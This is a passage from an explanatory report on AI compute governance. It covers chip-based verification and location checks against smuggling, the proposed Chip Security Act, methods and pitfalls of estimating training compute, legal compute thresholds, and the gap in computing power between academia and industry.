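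The obstacles that Brundage and colleagues named were mostly economic. A company that wants an enclave on a specialised chip has to pay to develop it again for every new design, and can recover the money only by selling chips of that design. If the work costs $10 million, it adds $10 to the cost of each chip when the company makes a million, and $1,000 when it makes 10,000. Many makers of AI accelerators were small compared with Intel or Nvidia, and some of their chips had such unusual layouts that an enclave might not suit them. Enclaves also depend on assumptions about the hardware that researchers have sometimes shown to be false, although Brundage and colleagues thought defeating one would still take relatively extreme measures.

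### Confidential computing on GPUs

Nvidia, which could spread the cost over more chips than most, now sells a data-centre GPU, the H100, with this kind of protection, known in the industry as confidential computing. O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, reported that the H100 has dedicated circuits to encrypt data passing between the GPU and the rest of the computer, which allows confidential computing on a single GPU. A company whose model fits on one H100 can therefore buy roughly the protection requested in the 2020 report.

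Training a frontier model can take more than 100,000 H100s, which constantly exchange data. O'Gara and colleagues thought that protecting a job run across several GPUs would probably require similar circuits for NVLink, the fast connection between Nvidia's chips, and that later generations might have them.

Companies have commercial reasons to want all this. It protects their customers' data, and it makes their models harder to steal.

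### Chips that report on their owners

The 2025 paper was mainly about hardware-enabled mechanisms, which are functions in AI chips or related equipment that help carry out a policy. Some would need new circuits, while others might need only an update to the firmware, the software built into a chip. O'Gara and colleagues described four such mechanisms, drawing on an August 2024 workshop of hardware, machine-learning and policy researchers.

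| Mechanism | What the chip would do | Nearest thing in use |
|---|---|---|
| Verifiable training and inference | Sign a record of how much work it has done, or of what kind | GPUs that already count many of the relevant quantities |
| Verifiable cluster configuration | Show which other chips it is connected to, or refuse connections beyond a limit | Management software that shows operators their own clusters |
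| Location verification | Answer timed signals from servers in known places | An Nvidia tool for tracking GPUs |
| Offline licensing | Slow down or stop after a set amount of work unless the owner gets a new licence | Intel On Demand, which unlocks features of a chip for customers who pay |

Offline licensing would be the most intrusive feature. A regulator would issue a licence as a signed digital file, and the chip would check the signature with a public key in its permanent memory. A meter would then count the work done, perhaps in clock cycles, the basic time steps of a processor. For a chip running at 1.5 billion cycles a second, a licence for about 3.9 × 10^15 cycles would last 30 days of continuous use, or longer if the chip was sometimes idle. Once those cycles were used up, the chip would slow down or shut off until its owner obtained another licence.

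Limits on cluster size could work in two ways. A manufacturer could build chips into a fixed group, with fast connections inside the group and slow connections to anything outside it. However, chips in large clusters fail fairly often, and a fixed group makes them hard to replace. Alternatively, each chip could check the identity of the others and refuse to connect to more than a set number of them, a number that a regulator could change.

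These mechanisms use much the same parts as an enclave: a secret key, a measurement and a signature. But designers of secure chips have mostly tried to protect the user from outsiders, whereas O'Gara and colleagues had to treat the user as a possible attacker. Hynes and colleagues had also assumed that the machine's owner might be hostile, but they could assume that the owner couldn't reach the inside of the processor. That assumption is much less safe when the owner is a government with its own laboratories. O'Gara and colleagues borrowed a scale with three kinds of owner: those who spend little on evasion and fear discovery, those who spend a lot but still want to hide it, and those who spend a lot and do not care who knows. Protection good enough for the first group may be useless against the third, which matters most for anyone who wants to use attestation to check a treaty.

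O'Gara and colleagues wanted engineers to develop tools that governments and developers could later choose whether to use. They did not propose that governments impose all four immediately. One argument that should appeal to chip companies was that the US government might have less reason to extend export controls to more countries if sellers could reliably show where their chips were. However, they thought officials would need extremely high confidence before removing existing controls. But they also repeated the warning by Sastry and colleagues about surveillance and concentrated power.

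New features can also take several years to get from design into production, and in the meantime companies sell more and more chips without them. O'Gara and colleagues therefore preferred mechanisms that engineers could add to existing chips. Location checks are the furthest along of these.

### Checking where a chip is

The argument for location checks is based on chip smuggling. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents reached China through 2025 in violation of US export controls. The median estimate, 660,000, would be about a third of all the compute in China.

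The leading method for checking a chip's location uses the fact that nothing travels faster than light. A server in a known place, called a landmark, sends the chip a challenge over the internet and times the round trip. The chip signs its reply with its secret key, which identifies it. If the reply takes *t* seconds, the chip is at most *ct*/2 away, where *c* is the speed of light, about 300,000 kilometres per second.

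If a chip is supposed to be in Kuala Lumpur, a regulator can use signal times to check that it is not in mainland China, which is more than 1,500 kilometres away. A signal would need at least 10 milliseconds to travel there and back. If a landmark in Kuala Lumpur receives a reply from the chip in four milliseconds, the chip is within 600 kilometres and cannot be in mainland China. A reply that takes 20 milliseconds does not show whether the chip is in Kuala Lumpur, because the delay could come from distance, congestion or a roundabout route. With several landmarks, a regulator can draw a circle around each one and look for the chip where the circles overlap.

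According to Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*, researchers have demonstrated the method on H100s. Satellite navigation would work less well because its signals are too weak to get through data centre walls and are easy to fake.

Estimates of the cost differ. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, a report by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, estimates that a software-only system would probably cost less than $1 million to set up and maintain for several years. Transformer cites an IAPS estimate that landmarks near the world's main data centres would require 100 to 500 new servers at about $25,000 a year each, or $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year in total. The estimate of less than $1 million looks plausible only if most of the servers already exist, which they may, since the H100 demonstration ran on servers from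 Google's cloud. Either amount is small compared with the value of the chips.

CSET's *Tracking AI Chips*, from September 2026, called the cost feasible but not trivial, and concluded that timed signals, with physical inspections of suspicious cases, would be the most robust and practical approach. CSET expected such a system to generate leads for investigators and make smuggling more expensive, but warned that the method had serious shortcomings that had received too little attention. CSET puts the accuracy at about 20 miles at best, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). That is enough to tell Malaysia from China, but not always enough to show which side of a nearby border a chip is on. Some data centres are also kept offline for security, and O'Gara and colleagues left open how a location check could work there.

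### What Nvidia requires and what Congress may require

In 2025 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said there was no evidence that anyone was diverting AI chips, and the company opposed "kill switches" and backdoors in its products. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called mandatory tracking "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who supports tracking, later told MIT Technology Review that Nvidia's representatives had said privately that the company could track its chips. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) repeats his account and adds that Nvidia never put this in writing.

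On 30 November 2026, Nvidia said it would require neoclouds outside the United States to use its free Fleet Intelligence tool (Martin, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*, 2026). Neoclouds are newer cloud companies that specialise in renting out AI chips. The tool combines data from the servers with signal delays to judge whether chips are where they should be, and already covers more than 100,000 GPUs (EconoTimes, *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations*, 2026). Location checks have gone beyond the prototype stage, though Nvidia gave no date for the new requirement to begin. Nvidia, which has an obvious interest in selling chips, is also setting this rule for its own customers. CSET had recommended that an independent, government-certified body run the servers to avoid conflicts of interest.

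Members of Congress introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025 to put tracking into law. It would direct the US Commerce Department to require a "chip security mechanism" for advanced AI chips sent abroad. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, examined the version that the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March 2026. The mechanism could be software, firmware, hardware or a physical measure. There are about four options, including timed signals and periodic audits at the customer's site. The Commerce Department would choose among them, so the bill could become law without requiring any new chip features. Rehman, a blogger without legal training, objected that periodic audits would give smugglers time to hide things, and argued that inspectors should arrive at random or at very short notice.

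Opponents have described the bill as a demand for backdoors. CAIS Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act*, a campaign group's defence of the bill, replies that the text explicitly forbids kill switches. But the passage it quotes only bars reading the act as *requiring* a mechanism that could hinder a chip's functions, such as a kill switch or a geofence (a feature that stops a chip working outside a set area). A company could apparently still add one voluntarily, but the bill would not compel anyone to adopt offline licensing of the kind O'Gara and colleagues described.

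As of 4 December 2026, Congress had not passed the bill. The day before, Tim Scott, the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, had agreed to attach it and two other export bills to the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. His was the last approval needed to include them, according to Faisal (2026) in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*. At a Senate hearing the same day, Huang acknowledged that people were smuggling computers with Nvidia chips into China. The original bill would have required the security mechanisms within 180 days. The March version allows a year, so if Congress enacts it in December 2026, the Commerce Department could wait until December 2027 to require anything.

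## Measuring and reporting the computing power behind a model

If chips produced signed records of their work, outsiders could check how much computing power a developer had used. Without such records, they depend on what developers choose to publish. By 2020 many research papers included a figure for training compute, but Brundage and colleagues pointed out that developers had no standard method for calculating it. Readers therefore could not safely compare figures from different companies.

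The second hardware recommendation in "Toward Trustworthy AI Development" (2020) was that one or more AI laboratories account for the compute behind a single project in great detail and report on whether others could do the same. The account would cover as much of the project's compute as feasible and be more precise than existing reports. The paper suggested that the laboratory look for ways to log compute automatically and work with computer systems researchers, who had struggled with similar problems for some time.

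Auditors were among the intended users of computing power figures. An auditor who finds that a company has much more computing power available than it says an AI project used can ask what the rest was used for, and may discover unreported work. Employees could use the same figures to see where their company's resources were going.

However, Brundage and colleagues declined to call for mandatory, uniform reporting. The accounting would cost money, nobody had defined what would count as success, and a method that suited a simple project might fail on a complicated one. They were also unsure who should see the results, since companies have trade secrets and government laboratories have security concerns. But a growing share of computing was taking place in very large data centres, so a few operators could introduce good methods for much of the field.

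### Two ways to estimate training compute

People who estimate training compute mostly use one of two formulas. The first needs only the size of the model and the amount of training data:

training FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

A token is a word or part of a word. When a language model processes a token, the computer does about one multiplication and one addition for each parameter, or 2 FLOP. Training triples this to 6 FLOP, as it did for ResNet, because the computer also works back through the network and does two more calculations for each layer, each about as large as the first. One is for the layer's parameters and the other is for its inputs.

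GPT-3 has 175 billion parameters, and OpenAI trained it on 300 billion tokens:

6 × (1.75 × 10^11) × (3 × 10^11) = 3.15 × 10^23 FLOP

OpenAI did the same calculation in its paper on GPT-3, *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), using a slightly more precise parameter count, and got 3.14 × 10^23. It left out the attention operation, which relates each token to the others in the text, because attention typically used less than 10% of the total computing power.

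The second formula is the hardware method that OpenAI used for AlexNet, with utilisation as the fraction of top speed that the chips achieve:

training FLOP ≈ chips × peak FLOP/s × utilisation × seconds

Meta's OPT-175B, a language model from 2022, is a convenient test of both formulas because Meta published its training logs. From those logs, a later Meta paper, *LLaMA* (2023), assumed that training took 34 days on 992 of Nvidia's A100 chips. The top speed of an A100 is 312 trillion FLOP/s, according to *Efficient Parallelization Layouts for Large-Scale Distributed Model Training* (2023). For large language models whose developers don't publish their utilisation, Epoch AI's *Estimating training compute of deep learning models* suggests assuming 30%. Since 34 days is about 2.94 million seconds, the estimate is:

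992 × (3.12 × 10^14) × 0.3 × (2.94 × 10^6) ≈ 2.7 × 10^23 FLOP

OPT-175B has the same number of parameters as GPT-3 and also trained on about 300 billion tokens, so the first formula gives 3.15 × 10^23 operations, about 15% more than the other estimate. The two would agree if utilisation were about 35%.

Epoch AI prefers the first formula when it has enough information, because the second usually involves guessing the utilisation, which varies a lot. It cites 25% for GPT-3 and 56.5% for Google's LaMDA. For a more recent language model, the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives 21% during steady training, but an average of 18% because the system was slow to warm up after each restart. An outsider who assumed 30% for that model would overestimate its compute by two thirds.

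Software tools called profilers are designed to count operations directly as a program runs, but Epoch AI found that they could be very inaccurate, partly because some leave out certain kinds of operation.

### Where the count breaks down

Both formulas count every FLOP equally, regardless of how precise the numbers are. Computers can store a number in 64, 32, 16 or 8 bits, and shorter formats are less precise but faster. An 8-bit multiplication needs much less hardware than a 64-bit one, so two developers can report the same total after using very different amounts of hardware. Epoch AI's *Estimation*, which sets out the current rules for its database, does not adjust for this.

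An outsider using the hardware formula also has to know which number format the developer used, because a chip's top speed depends on it. Epoch AI's averages for chips in use in 2021 are about 65 trillion FLOP/s at 32 bits and 366 trillion at 16 bits, so a wrong guess could make the estimate more than five times too high or too low. Papers often omit the format, and some researchers may not know it. Epoch AI asked a few PhD students whether they had tried to optimise their training runs, and summarised the typical answer as "I press the train button and wait".

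The parameter formula can produce even larger errors. It assumes that every parameter is used for every token, but many recent models are divided into parts, called experts, and use only a few of them at a time. Trinity Large has 400 billion parameters but uses only 13 billion for each token. *ÜberWeb* (2026), a paper on multilingual training data, counts only these active parameters and estimates that training the model on 17 trillion tokens took 1.3 × 10^24 FLOP. Counting all 400 billion would give 4.1 × 10^25 FLOP, about 30 times too much.

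The number 6 is also wrong for reinforcement learning, a later stage of training in which the model generates many answers and the developer's software rewards the good ones. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) counts 10 FLOP per parameter for each token: 2 to generate it, 2 to run a second model for comparison, and 6 to train on the result. The hardware formula is also less reliable here, because some of the chips may be idle most of the time until there are answers to train on.

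Many projects start from a model that someone else has trained. A developer could adapt a model the size of GPT-3 with 10^21 FLOP and truthfully report that figure, although the system's abilities depend on more than 300 times as much earlier computation. Epoch AI therefore includes the original model's compute in the total and records the later adjustment, called fine-tuning, separately. This is sensible for a single model, but adding up the totals for several models adapted from the same original would count its training repeatedly.

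The usual figures also exclude the compute used to run a model after its release. This is reasonable for measuring what it took to make the model, but it leaves out much of what a company's chips are doing. The boundary between making a model and running it is also less clear than it used to be, because developers now run finished models to produce synthetic data (artificial examples) for training the next model.

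### What one project used in full

A larger omission is the computing done before the final training run. Developers test different settings and mixtures of data, and some of their runs fail. A large group of researchers trained BLOOM, an open language model, on a French supercomputer. *BLOOM* (2022) estimates that the final run caused about 37% of the carbon emissions from the project's computing, and that intermediate runs, tests and other processes caused the rest.

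The closest match to the detailed account that Brundage and colleagues wanted came six years later from the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit laboratory. In *The Hidden Cost of Thinking*, Morrison, Smith and Strubell (2026) recorded the computing power behind Olmo 3, a family of open language models with 7 billion and 32 billion parameters. They were studying environmental impact, so they reported chip hours, energy, carbon and water, but not FLOP.

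| Work on Olmo 3 | Chip-hours | Chips |
|---|---|---|
| Final training runs | 1.49 million | Nvidia H100 |
| Experiments, tests of settings and failed runs | 6.85 million | Nvidia H100 |
| Generating synthetic data | 4.87 million | AMD MI250X |

Development therefore took 82% of the H100 time. Morrison and colleagues counted the AMD hours separately because an hour on one kind of chip is not equivalent to an hour on the other. This is a simple case of the mixed hardware that Brundage and colleagues had expected to cause trouble. In an earlier project, Morrison and others had found that development took only about half the total. Morrison and colleagues attribute the increase to the number of training stages, each of which needs its own experiments. During reinforcement learning, the chips that did the training were idle about 75% of the time.

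Companies seem to have similar proportions. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, examined OpenAI and two smaller Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai, which had disclosed their spending when they prepared to go public. Final runs took between 10% and 23% of spending on research computing, according to Morrison and colleagues' summary of the results. These percentages measure money, and the percentages of FLOP may differ. If experiments use chips less efficiently than final runs, as Morrison and colleagues argue, development's share would be smaller in FLOP than in money, because a chip that runs at lower utilisation performs fewer operations in an hour. Morrison and colleagues mistakenly conclude that it would be larger.

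These proportions make the auditor's job harder. Suppose a company runs 10,000 H100s for 90 days at 40% utilisation. Each chip has a top speed of 989 trillion FLOP/s, so together they perform about 3 × 10^25 FLOP. If the company reports a final run of 5 × 10^24 FLOP, the auditor cannot account for about five sixths of the compute. The rest might have gone to a secret project, but it is also about what one would expect from a laboratory that experiments as much as the Allen Institute did. To tell the difference, the auditor would need records of the experiments too, which is a good argument for the comprehensive accounting that Brundage and colleagues proposed.

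Morrison and colleagues showed that full reporting is feasible for a fairly complicated project, Olmo 3, and they use this to rebut claims that such reporting is impractical. But Olmo 3 is far smaller than the leading commercial models, and its developer publishes much more than most. The leading companies may have done similar accounting in private. Morrison and colleagues say that model developers leave development compute almost entirely unreported, and they ask companies to publish at least one extra number, the ratio of development compute to the compute used in the final run.

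### Datasets built by outsiders

Most developers did not report compute consistently, so other researchers worked it out. The dataset behind the 2022 study by Sevilla and colleagues included only systems that learned from data, came with experimental results and improved on earlier work. Each system also had to be notable, for example by having more than 1,000 citations or historical importance. Sevilla and colleagues admitted that their selection was subjective for systems from 2020 onwards, which had had less time to collect citations.

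When a paper did not state its training compute, they estimated it with the two formulas and wrote their reasoning beside each entry so that others could check it. They counted only the final training run, because papers rarely described the earlier ones. For a few systems they tried both methods, and the answers differed by up to a factor of two, so they expected most of their estimates to be accurate to within about that factor. To reflect this uncertainty in their growth rates, they repeated the calculation 1,000 times, each time multiplying every estimate by a random number between a half and two.

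An error of that size matters little for a trend that covers many orders of magnitude. The choice of systems is a more serious weakness, because the dataset is weighted towards academic publications in English and has less on commercial systems whose makers publish few details. Sevilla and colleagues warned readers against drawing strong conclusions from the dataset.

Epoch AI, which Sevilla went on to lead, has since expanded the collection. By 2024 its database covered 796 notable models, according to *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (2024). It now gives each entry one of three confidence ratings, which also take account of uncertainty about the model's size and training data:

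- Confident: the true figure is probably within a factor of 3.
- Likely: within a factor of 10.
- Speculative: within a factor of about 31.

In each case "probably" means a 90% chance. The estimate for GPT-4 is in the least certain group, because Epoch AI had to rely on second-hand reports of its training time and hardware. OpenAI had published the full calculation for GPT-3 less than three years before GPT-4 came out, so outsiders know less about the compute behind GPT-4, the more important model. In *Please Report Your Compute*, Epoch AI asks researchers to report their compute routinely, partly because the figures could support regulation.

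### The case for government monitoring

Governments could also collect such figures themselves. In *Why and How Governments Should Monitor AI Development* (2021), Jess Whittlestone of Cambridge and Jack Clark of Anthropic argued that AI kept surprising governments because they had no regular way of measuring it. Most of their proposal concerned other things, such as testing facial recognition systems for bias, but it involved compute in three ways.

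Officials could read research papers and record how much compute each result needed, much as Amodei and Hernandez did in 2018. This would show which kinds of research depended on large computers and who could afford them. If the cost of some projects rose tenfold or a hundredfold, a government could fund at least a few researchers to work at that scale.

Whittlestone and Clark cited the scaling laws as evidence that the compute behind a language model is directly related to its potential for benefit and harm. A government that knew where people were using large amounts of compute would therefore have some idea of who was about to release a powerful system. One of the pilot projects they suggested would track which organisations controlled the main inputs to AI, including computing power, so that policymakers would know whom they might need to regulate.

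In a footnote, however, they ruled out privileged access to company information. Officials would study commercially available products and learn no more than an ordinary customer could. A customer can test a product for bias but cannot see how much compute was used to train it. The early warning system would work only while companies continued to publish, and companies largely stopped publishing for their most powerful models. When governments began to use compute in this way, they required companies to report it.

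### Thresholds in law

Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023, contained the first such requirement in the United States. It required the Commerce Department to collect reports from any company training, or planning to train, a model using more than 10^26 operations. For models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA, the threshold was 10^23. Companies had to describe their training plans, security and safety test results.

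The order also required owners of large clusters to report their location and computing power. The reporting threshold was a top speed of 10^20 FLOP/s in one data centre. At 40% utilisation, a cluster at that speed would take 29 days to perform 10^26 operations. For the largest projects, the order would have given officials rough figures for the compute available and the compute used, which the 2020 report wanted auditors to compare. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, before the Commerce Department had completed a permanent rule.

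| Rule | Threshold | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| US Executive Order 14110 | 10^26 operations | Revoked in January 2025 |
| EU AI Act | 10^25 FLOP | Duties in force since August 2025 |
| California's SB 53 | 10^26 operations | In force since January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | 10^26 operations | Signed in December 2025, due to take effect in January 2027 |

The European Union's threshold is a tenth of the American one. Under the AI Act, which became law in 2024, regulators presume that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. The developer has to notify the European Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold, or of learning that it will. Compute suits this purpose because a developer can estimate it from a training plan, before there is a model to test. The developer may argue that its model does not pose systemic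 risk, and the Commission may add models that fall below the threshold. The Commission may also change the threshold, which it will probably need to do as AI gets cheaper. It can fine developers of these models from August 2026.

California and New York kept the compute threshold from the revoked federal order in their own laws. California's SB 53 requires developers above the threshold to publish certain information about their models and report serious safety incidents, with further duties for those with annual revenue above $500 million. Like the federal order, it counts integer operations (arithmetic on whole numbers) as well as floating-point ones, so a developer can't avoid the law by changing the number format. No federal law has replaced the order, so these two state laws are the closest the United States has to a general compute threshold for AI models.

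Legislators have settled some of the questions that made compute hard to count. When a developer builds on an existing model, California includes the compute used to train that model. The EU counts the compute used for synthetic data and fine-tuning as well as for the main training run. Guidelines that the Commission published in July 2025 give the two standard formulas for estimating compute. Under the same guidelines, a company that modifies someone else's general-purpose model generally takes on a developer's duties if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute.

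Counting experiments could push a model over a regulatory threshold. If all the H100s in the Olmo 3 project had run at 40% utilisation, the final runs for both sizes of model would have taken about 2 × 10^24 FLOP, well below the European threshold, while the whole project would have taken about 1.2 × 10^25, which is above it. The true total was probably lower, given how long some of the chips were idle, but a law that counted every failed run would cover many more developers than one that counted only the final runs.

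The EU now requires some of the uniform reporting that Brundage and colleagues declined to recommend. Most developers of general-purpose models, including many whose models used far less than 10^25 FLOP, must record their training compute in technical documents and show these to the Commission's AI Office on request. Neither they nor developers in California have to publish the figure. Outsiders still rely on estimates, which are often too rough to show whether a secretive company's model exceeds a threshold. If Epoch AI gave a model a speculative estimate of 2 × 10^25 FLOP, the true figure could be from about 6 × 10^23, far below both thresholds, to 6 × 10^26, well above them.

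## Computing power for academic researchers

A claim about an AI system is more believable when somebody with no stake in the company has tested it. University researchers are obvious candidates to do this testing, but by 2020 many lacked the computers for it. In a report that year, Brundage and colleagues recommended that government funding bodies give academics substantially more computing power to check companies' claims. Other supporters of public compute had broader aims, hoping it would train more specialists or reduce dependence on foreign suppliers.

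### Computers for checking claims

The report listed four uses for the extra compute:

- Building open alternatives to commercial systems. Companies still published most of their research in 2020, so a university group that wanted to build a free equivalent of a commercial model often lacked only the computers.
- Testing commercial models. Anyone with remote access can question a model without much compute. A local copy makes testing easier and may reveal problems that remote tests miss, but the largest models need several machines.
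- Using AI to test AI. An automated tester can adapt its questions as it goes, looking for failures and hidden biases. As models become more complex, this kind of search may need more and more compute.
- Checking claims about compute. A group that repeats a training run can find out whether it takes as much compute as the developer reported.

A researcher can query a model for a few dollars, but repeating its training run takes as much computation as the original. For GPT-3, that would have cost about $4.6 million, according to an estimate cited by Sevilla and colleagues. Brundage and colleagues acknowledged that someone checking a model may need less compute than its developer, but assumed that more compute would still help because checking might require running the model many times. They also noted that the money spent on compute would have other good uses.

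Two of the four uses, open alternatives and checks on compute, relied on companies continuing to publish their methods. A university with enough chips to train a model like GPT-4 would still not know exactly how OpenAI trained GPT-4.

Google, Amazon and Microsoft already gave some academics free computing power. Brundage and colleagues doubted that this was a reliable long-term solution, because the size of such programmes depends on how well the companies are doing. It would also be awkward for researchers to depend on companies for the computing power needed to check those companies' claims.

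The argument assumes that academics can provide scrutiny that companies' own staff cannot. Besiroglu, Bergerson and colleagues (2024) defended this assumption in *The Compute Divide in Machine Learning*. Academics are freer to publish unflattering results; a Google researcher reportedly lost their job after co-writing a paper on the risks of large language models. Academics also share more of their work. In a sample of 94 papers that presented new models at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, about 81% of all-academic teams had released their code, compared with an estimated 49% of all-industry teams. However, companies have commercial reasons to find flaws in their products, and they can watch how a system behaves with large numbers of real users, which academics usually can't.

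### Evidence of a compute divide

In *The De-democratization of AI*, Ahmed and Wahed (2020) called the gap between large technology firms and less prestigious universities the "compute divide", and tried to measure its effect on who publishes AI research. They collected 171,394 papers presented at 57 leading computer science conferences from 2000 to 2019. Ten conferences were on AI, and the other 47 were on subjects such as software engineering and mobile computing.

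AlexNet's success in a 2012 image-recognition contest surprised most of the field. It led researchers to adopt deep learning, which uses neural networks with many layers, and the graphics chips that make it practical. Ahmed and Wahed treated this shift as a natural experiment. They used the 47 other conferences to predict how many papers each group of institutions would have published at the AI conferences without the shift, then subtracted that prediction from the actual number.

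| Group | Estimated change in papers per AI conference per year |
|---|---|
| 46 large technology firms | +44 |
| Universities ranked 1–50 | +40 |
| Universities ranked 51–100 | No clear change |
| Universities ranked 101–200 | No clear change |
| Universities ranked 201–300 | −14 |
| Universities ranked 301–500 | −6 |

For technology firms, the difference rose steeply to about 180 papers per conference by 2019, which the average does not show. When Ahmed and Wahed divided the credit for each paper among its authors, universities ranked 51 to 200 lost ground too. They also found no effect in two tests where there should have been none, one on software engineering conferences and one that moved the change to 2009.

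The top 50 universities gained almost as much as the largest technology firms, so companies did not simply displace academics. About two thirds of the universities' gain, or 26 papers per conference, came from work written jointly with firms. This is a problem for the scrutiny argument, because the academics with the best access to large computers may often be the ones who collaborate with the companies they are supposed to check.

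It is less certain that compute caused the split. Deep learning also made large datasets and experienced staff more valuable, and Ahmed and Wahed cite a finding that large firms recruited 180 academics from North American universities between 2004 and 2018. They measured compute using OpenAI's estimate for the best-known models, which gave one number per year for all institutions, so anything else that grew quickly over the same period, such as salaries for AI researchers, might have fitted the data just as well. They also compared the words in papers' abstracts and found that firms and top universities mentioned graphics chips more often, while lower-ranked universities wrote more about older methods and the cost of computation. A shortage of compute at lower-ranked universities would explain this difference, but they may also have been short of specialists.

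The evidence is stronger for the largest models. Sevilla and colleagues thought companies' bigger budgets had probably made the late-2015 jump in training compute possible. In *Compute Funds and Pre-trained Models* (2022), Anderljung, Heim and Shevlane cited an analysis in which private laboratories had produced every system since 2016 that set a new record for compute.

Besiroglu and colleagues examined 650 notable models and identified those in the top quarter for compute when they were released. Academic laboratories produced about 65% of these in the early 2010s and about 10% in the early 2020s. In 2022, industry-only teams produced about 81%. The largest academic model trained on unlabelled data was ProtT5-XXL, a protein model. Its developers used supercomputers at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, but training it took less than 1% of the compute used for the largest industry model.

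The gap between industry and academia has not closed since. According to *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?* (2026), industry produced nearly 90% of notable AI models in 2024, and Epoch AI identified none from academia. The same paper cites a 2024 survey in which a typical academic AI researcher could use about four GPUs at a time, and 85% of respondents had no budget for cloud computing. Four H100 GPUs running at 40% of their top speed would take more than six years to repeat the training of GPT-3, a model from 2020.

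### What researchers said they lacked

Most AI researchers do not want to train the next GPT-3, however, and the compute divide does not mean that compute is what they need most. In mid-2022 CSET surveyed AI researchers in the United States about this, and published the results in 2023 as *The Main Resource Is the Human*. *Resource Democratization* (Gelles, Kinoshita and colleagues, 2024) gave a fuller account. The survey received 410 complete responses and 123 partial ones. Of those who completed it, 67% worked in academia and 29% in industry.

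Ninety per cent of the researchers surveyed said specialised knowledge, talent or skills had been very or extremely important to their most significant recent project, compared with 52% for large amounts of compute and 51% for unique data. If their budget doubled, about half said they would first hire people, and about a fifth said they would first buy compute. They had rejected or abandoned projects more often for lack of data or available researchers than for lack of compute.

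The survey also found little difference between academics and industry researchers. Academics spent less money on compute for their most demanding project but reported a similar number of GPU-hours (one chip running for one hour). They were no more worried than industry researchers that a shortage would limit their future work. Brundage and colleagues had given compute as one reason academics were moving to industry, but most academics in CSET's survey did not name it as a major factor that could make them leave.

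These results are hard to reconcile with a large compute divide. One possible explanation is that an hour on an old chip counts the same as an hour on a new one, and Gelles and colleagues acknowledged that academics might be using slower chips. Besiroglu and colleagues measured chip speed and found that industry teams at NeurIPS in 2021 reported hardware about five times as powerful as that of academics. About 30% of industry teams had better hardware than the best-equipped academics, while some others had about the same hardware as academics. The typical industry researcher may therefore not be far ahead, even though a minority of industry teams have far more compute than any university.

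Researchers also choose projects they can carry out. One respondent deliberately picked work that a lack of compute would not block, and thought there were several lifetimes of such work. A researcher like this would report no shortage, but would not be testing the largest models. Respondents who already used the most compute worried most about getting enough, especially if they were academics.

CSET's survey has weaknesses too. Gelles and colleagues compiled contact details for about 31,000 researchers, and fewer than 2% of that number responded. The survey also predates ChatGPT's release in November 2022, and compute needs have grown considerably since. Still, in *The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research*, Hao, Huang and colleagues (2025) reported a similar result for research on foundation models, the large general-purpose models that others adapt. They found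 no strong correlation between the amount of compute and whether researchers worked in academia or industry.

The survey is a good reason to doubt that giving everyone compute would transform academic AI research. It is weaker evidence against the scrutiny argument, which depends only on a few well-equipped groups being able to examine the largest models.

### Why give compute instead of money?

If talent matters more than compute to most researchers, a government could give them money and let them decide how to spend it. In the 2021 list of research ideas he compiled with Carlier, Anderljung asked why supporters of compute funds preferred to provide compute directly. The list includes two main answers.

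One reason for a government to give researchers compute instead of money is that compute is cheaper in bulk, and a government can bargain for thousands of researchers at once. If this saves 30%, the government can spend $70,000 on compute that would cost a researcher $100,000. But the saving is wasted on a researcher who would rather have spent the money on an assistant.

Academics may also buy too little compute when left to themselves. They might underestimate how useful it is, although Anderljung thought it more plausible that they face obstacles to buying it. A university's administration may block the purchase, or a funding body may prefer to pay for graduate students rather than millions of dollars' worth of compute. If such obstacles are the problem, a government could also remove them by changing the rules for grants.

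The argument for giving researchers money rather than compute is that they know their own needs. When CSET asked which kinds of government help would be useful, 325 respondents chose grants and 268 chose compute, and they could choose both. One wrote that "government is generally bad at predicting what resources will be needed". Five others doubted that government computers would stay accessible and up to date. Some pointed out that moving a project to an unfamiliar system takes time and technical staff, which free compute doesn't include. The preference for grants is not surprising, since they can pay for salaries as well as compute.

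Anderljung raised a more serious difficulty, which is that academics and companies have different incentives. Companies do compute-intensive research to use the results in products and attract talented staff. Academics want citations, and they might get more by hiring a postdoctoral researcher than by spending the same money on compute. He concluded that academics would probably need more than easy access to compute to compete with companies in this kind of research.

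Later evidence on citations is mixed. Hao and colleagues found that papers on foundation models tended to receive more citations when they used more compute. *More Computational Resources Do Not Ensure Higher Scholarly Impact* (2026), a study of papers from leading language technology conferences, reached the conclusion stated in its title. Even a strong correlation would not settle Anderljung's question, which is how many citations the same money would bring if a group spent it on people. Well-funded groups may also attract citations for reasons other than compute.

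If the aim is scrutiny, whether academics receive compute or money may matter less than the conditions attached. An academic with free compute can spend all of it trying to beat a company's benchmark score. Besiroglu and colleagues recommended that public schemes prioritize work that companies are likely to neglect, such as interpreting large models, making them safer, and building open models for tropical diseases or less widely spoken languages.

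CSET warned that providing large amounts of computing power publicly might widen existing inequalities, because the people best prepared to use more of it are those who already use a lot. From 2014 to 2023, researchers at R1 universities (the top research category in the United States) made up about 71% of the users of national computing resources and used roughly three quarters of the computing time, according to *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?*.

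### Studying models that companies have trained

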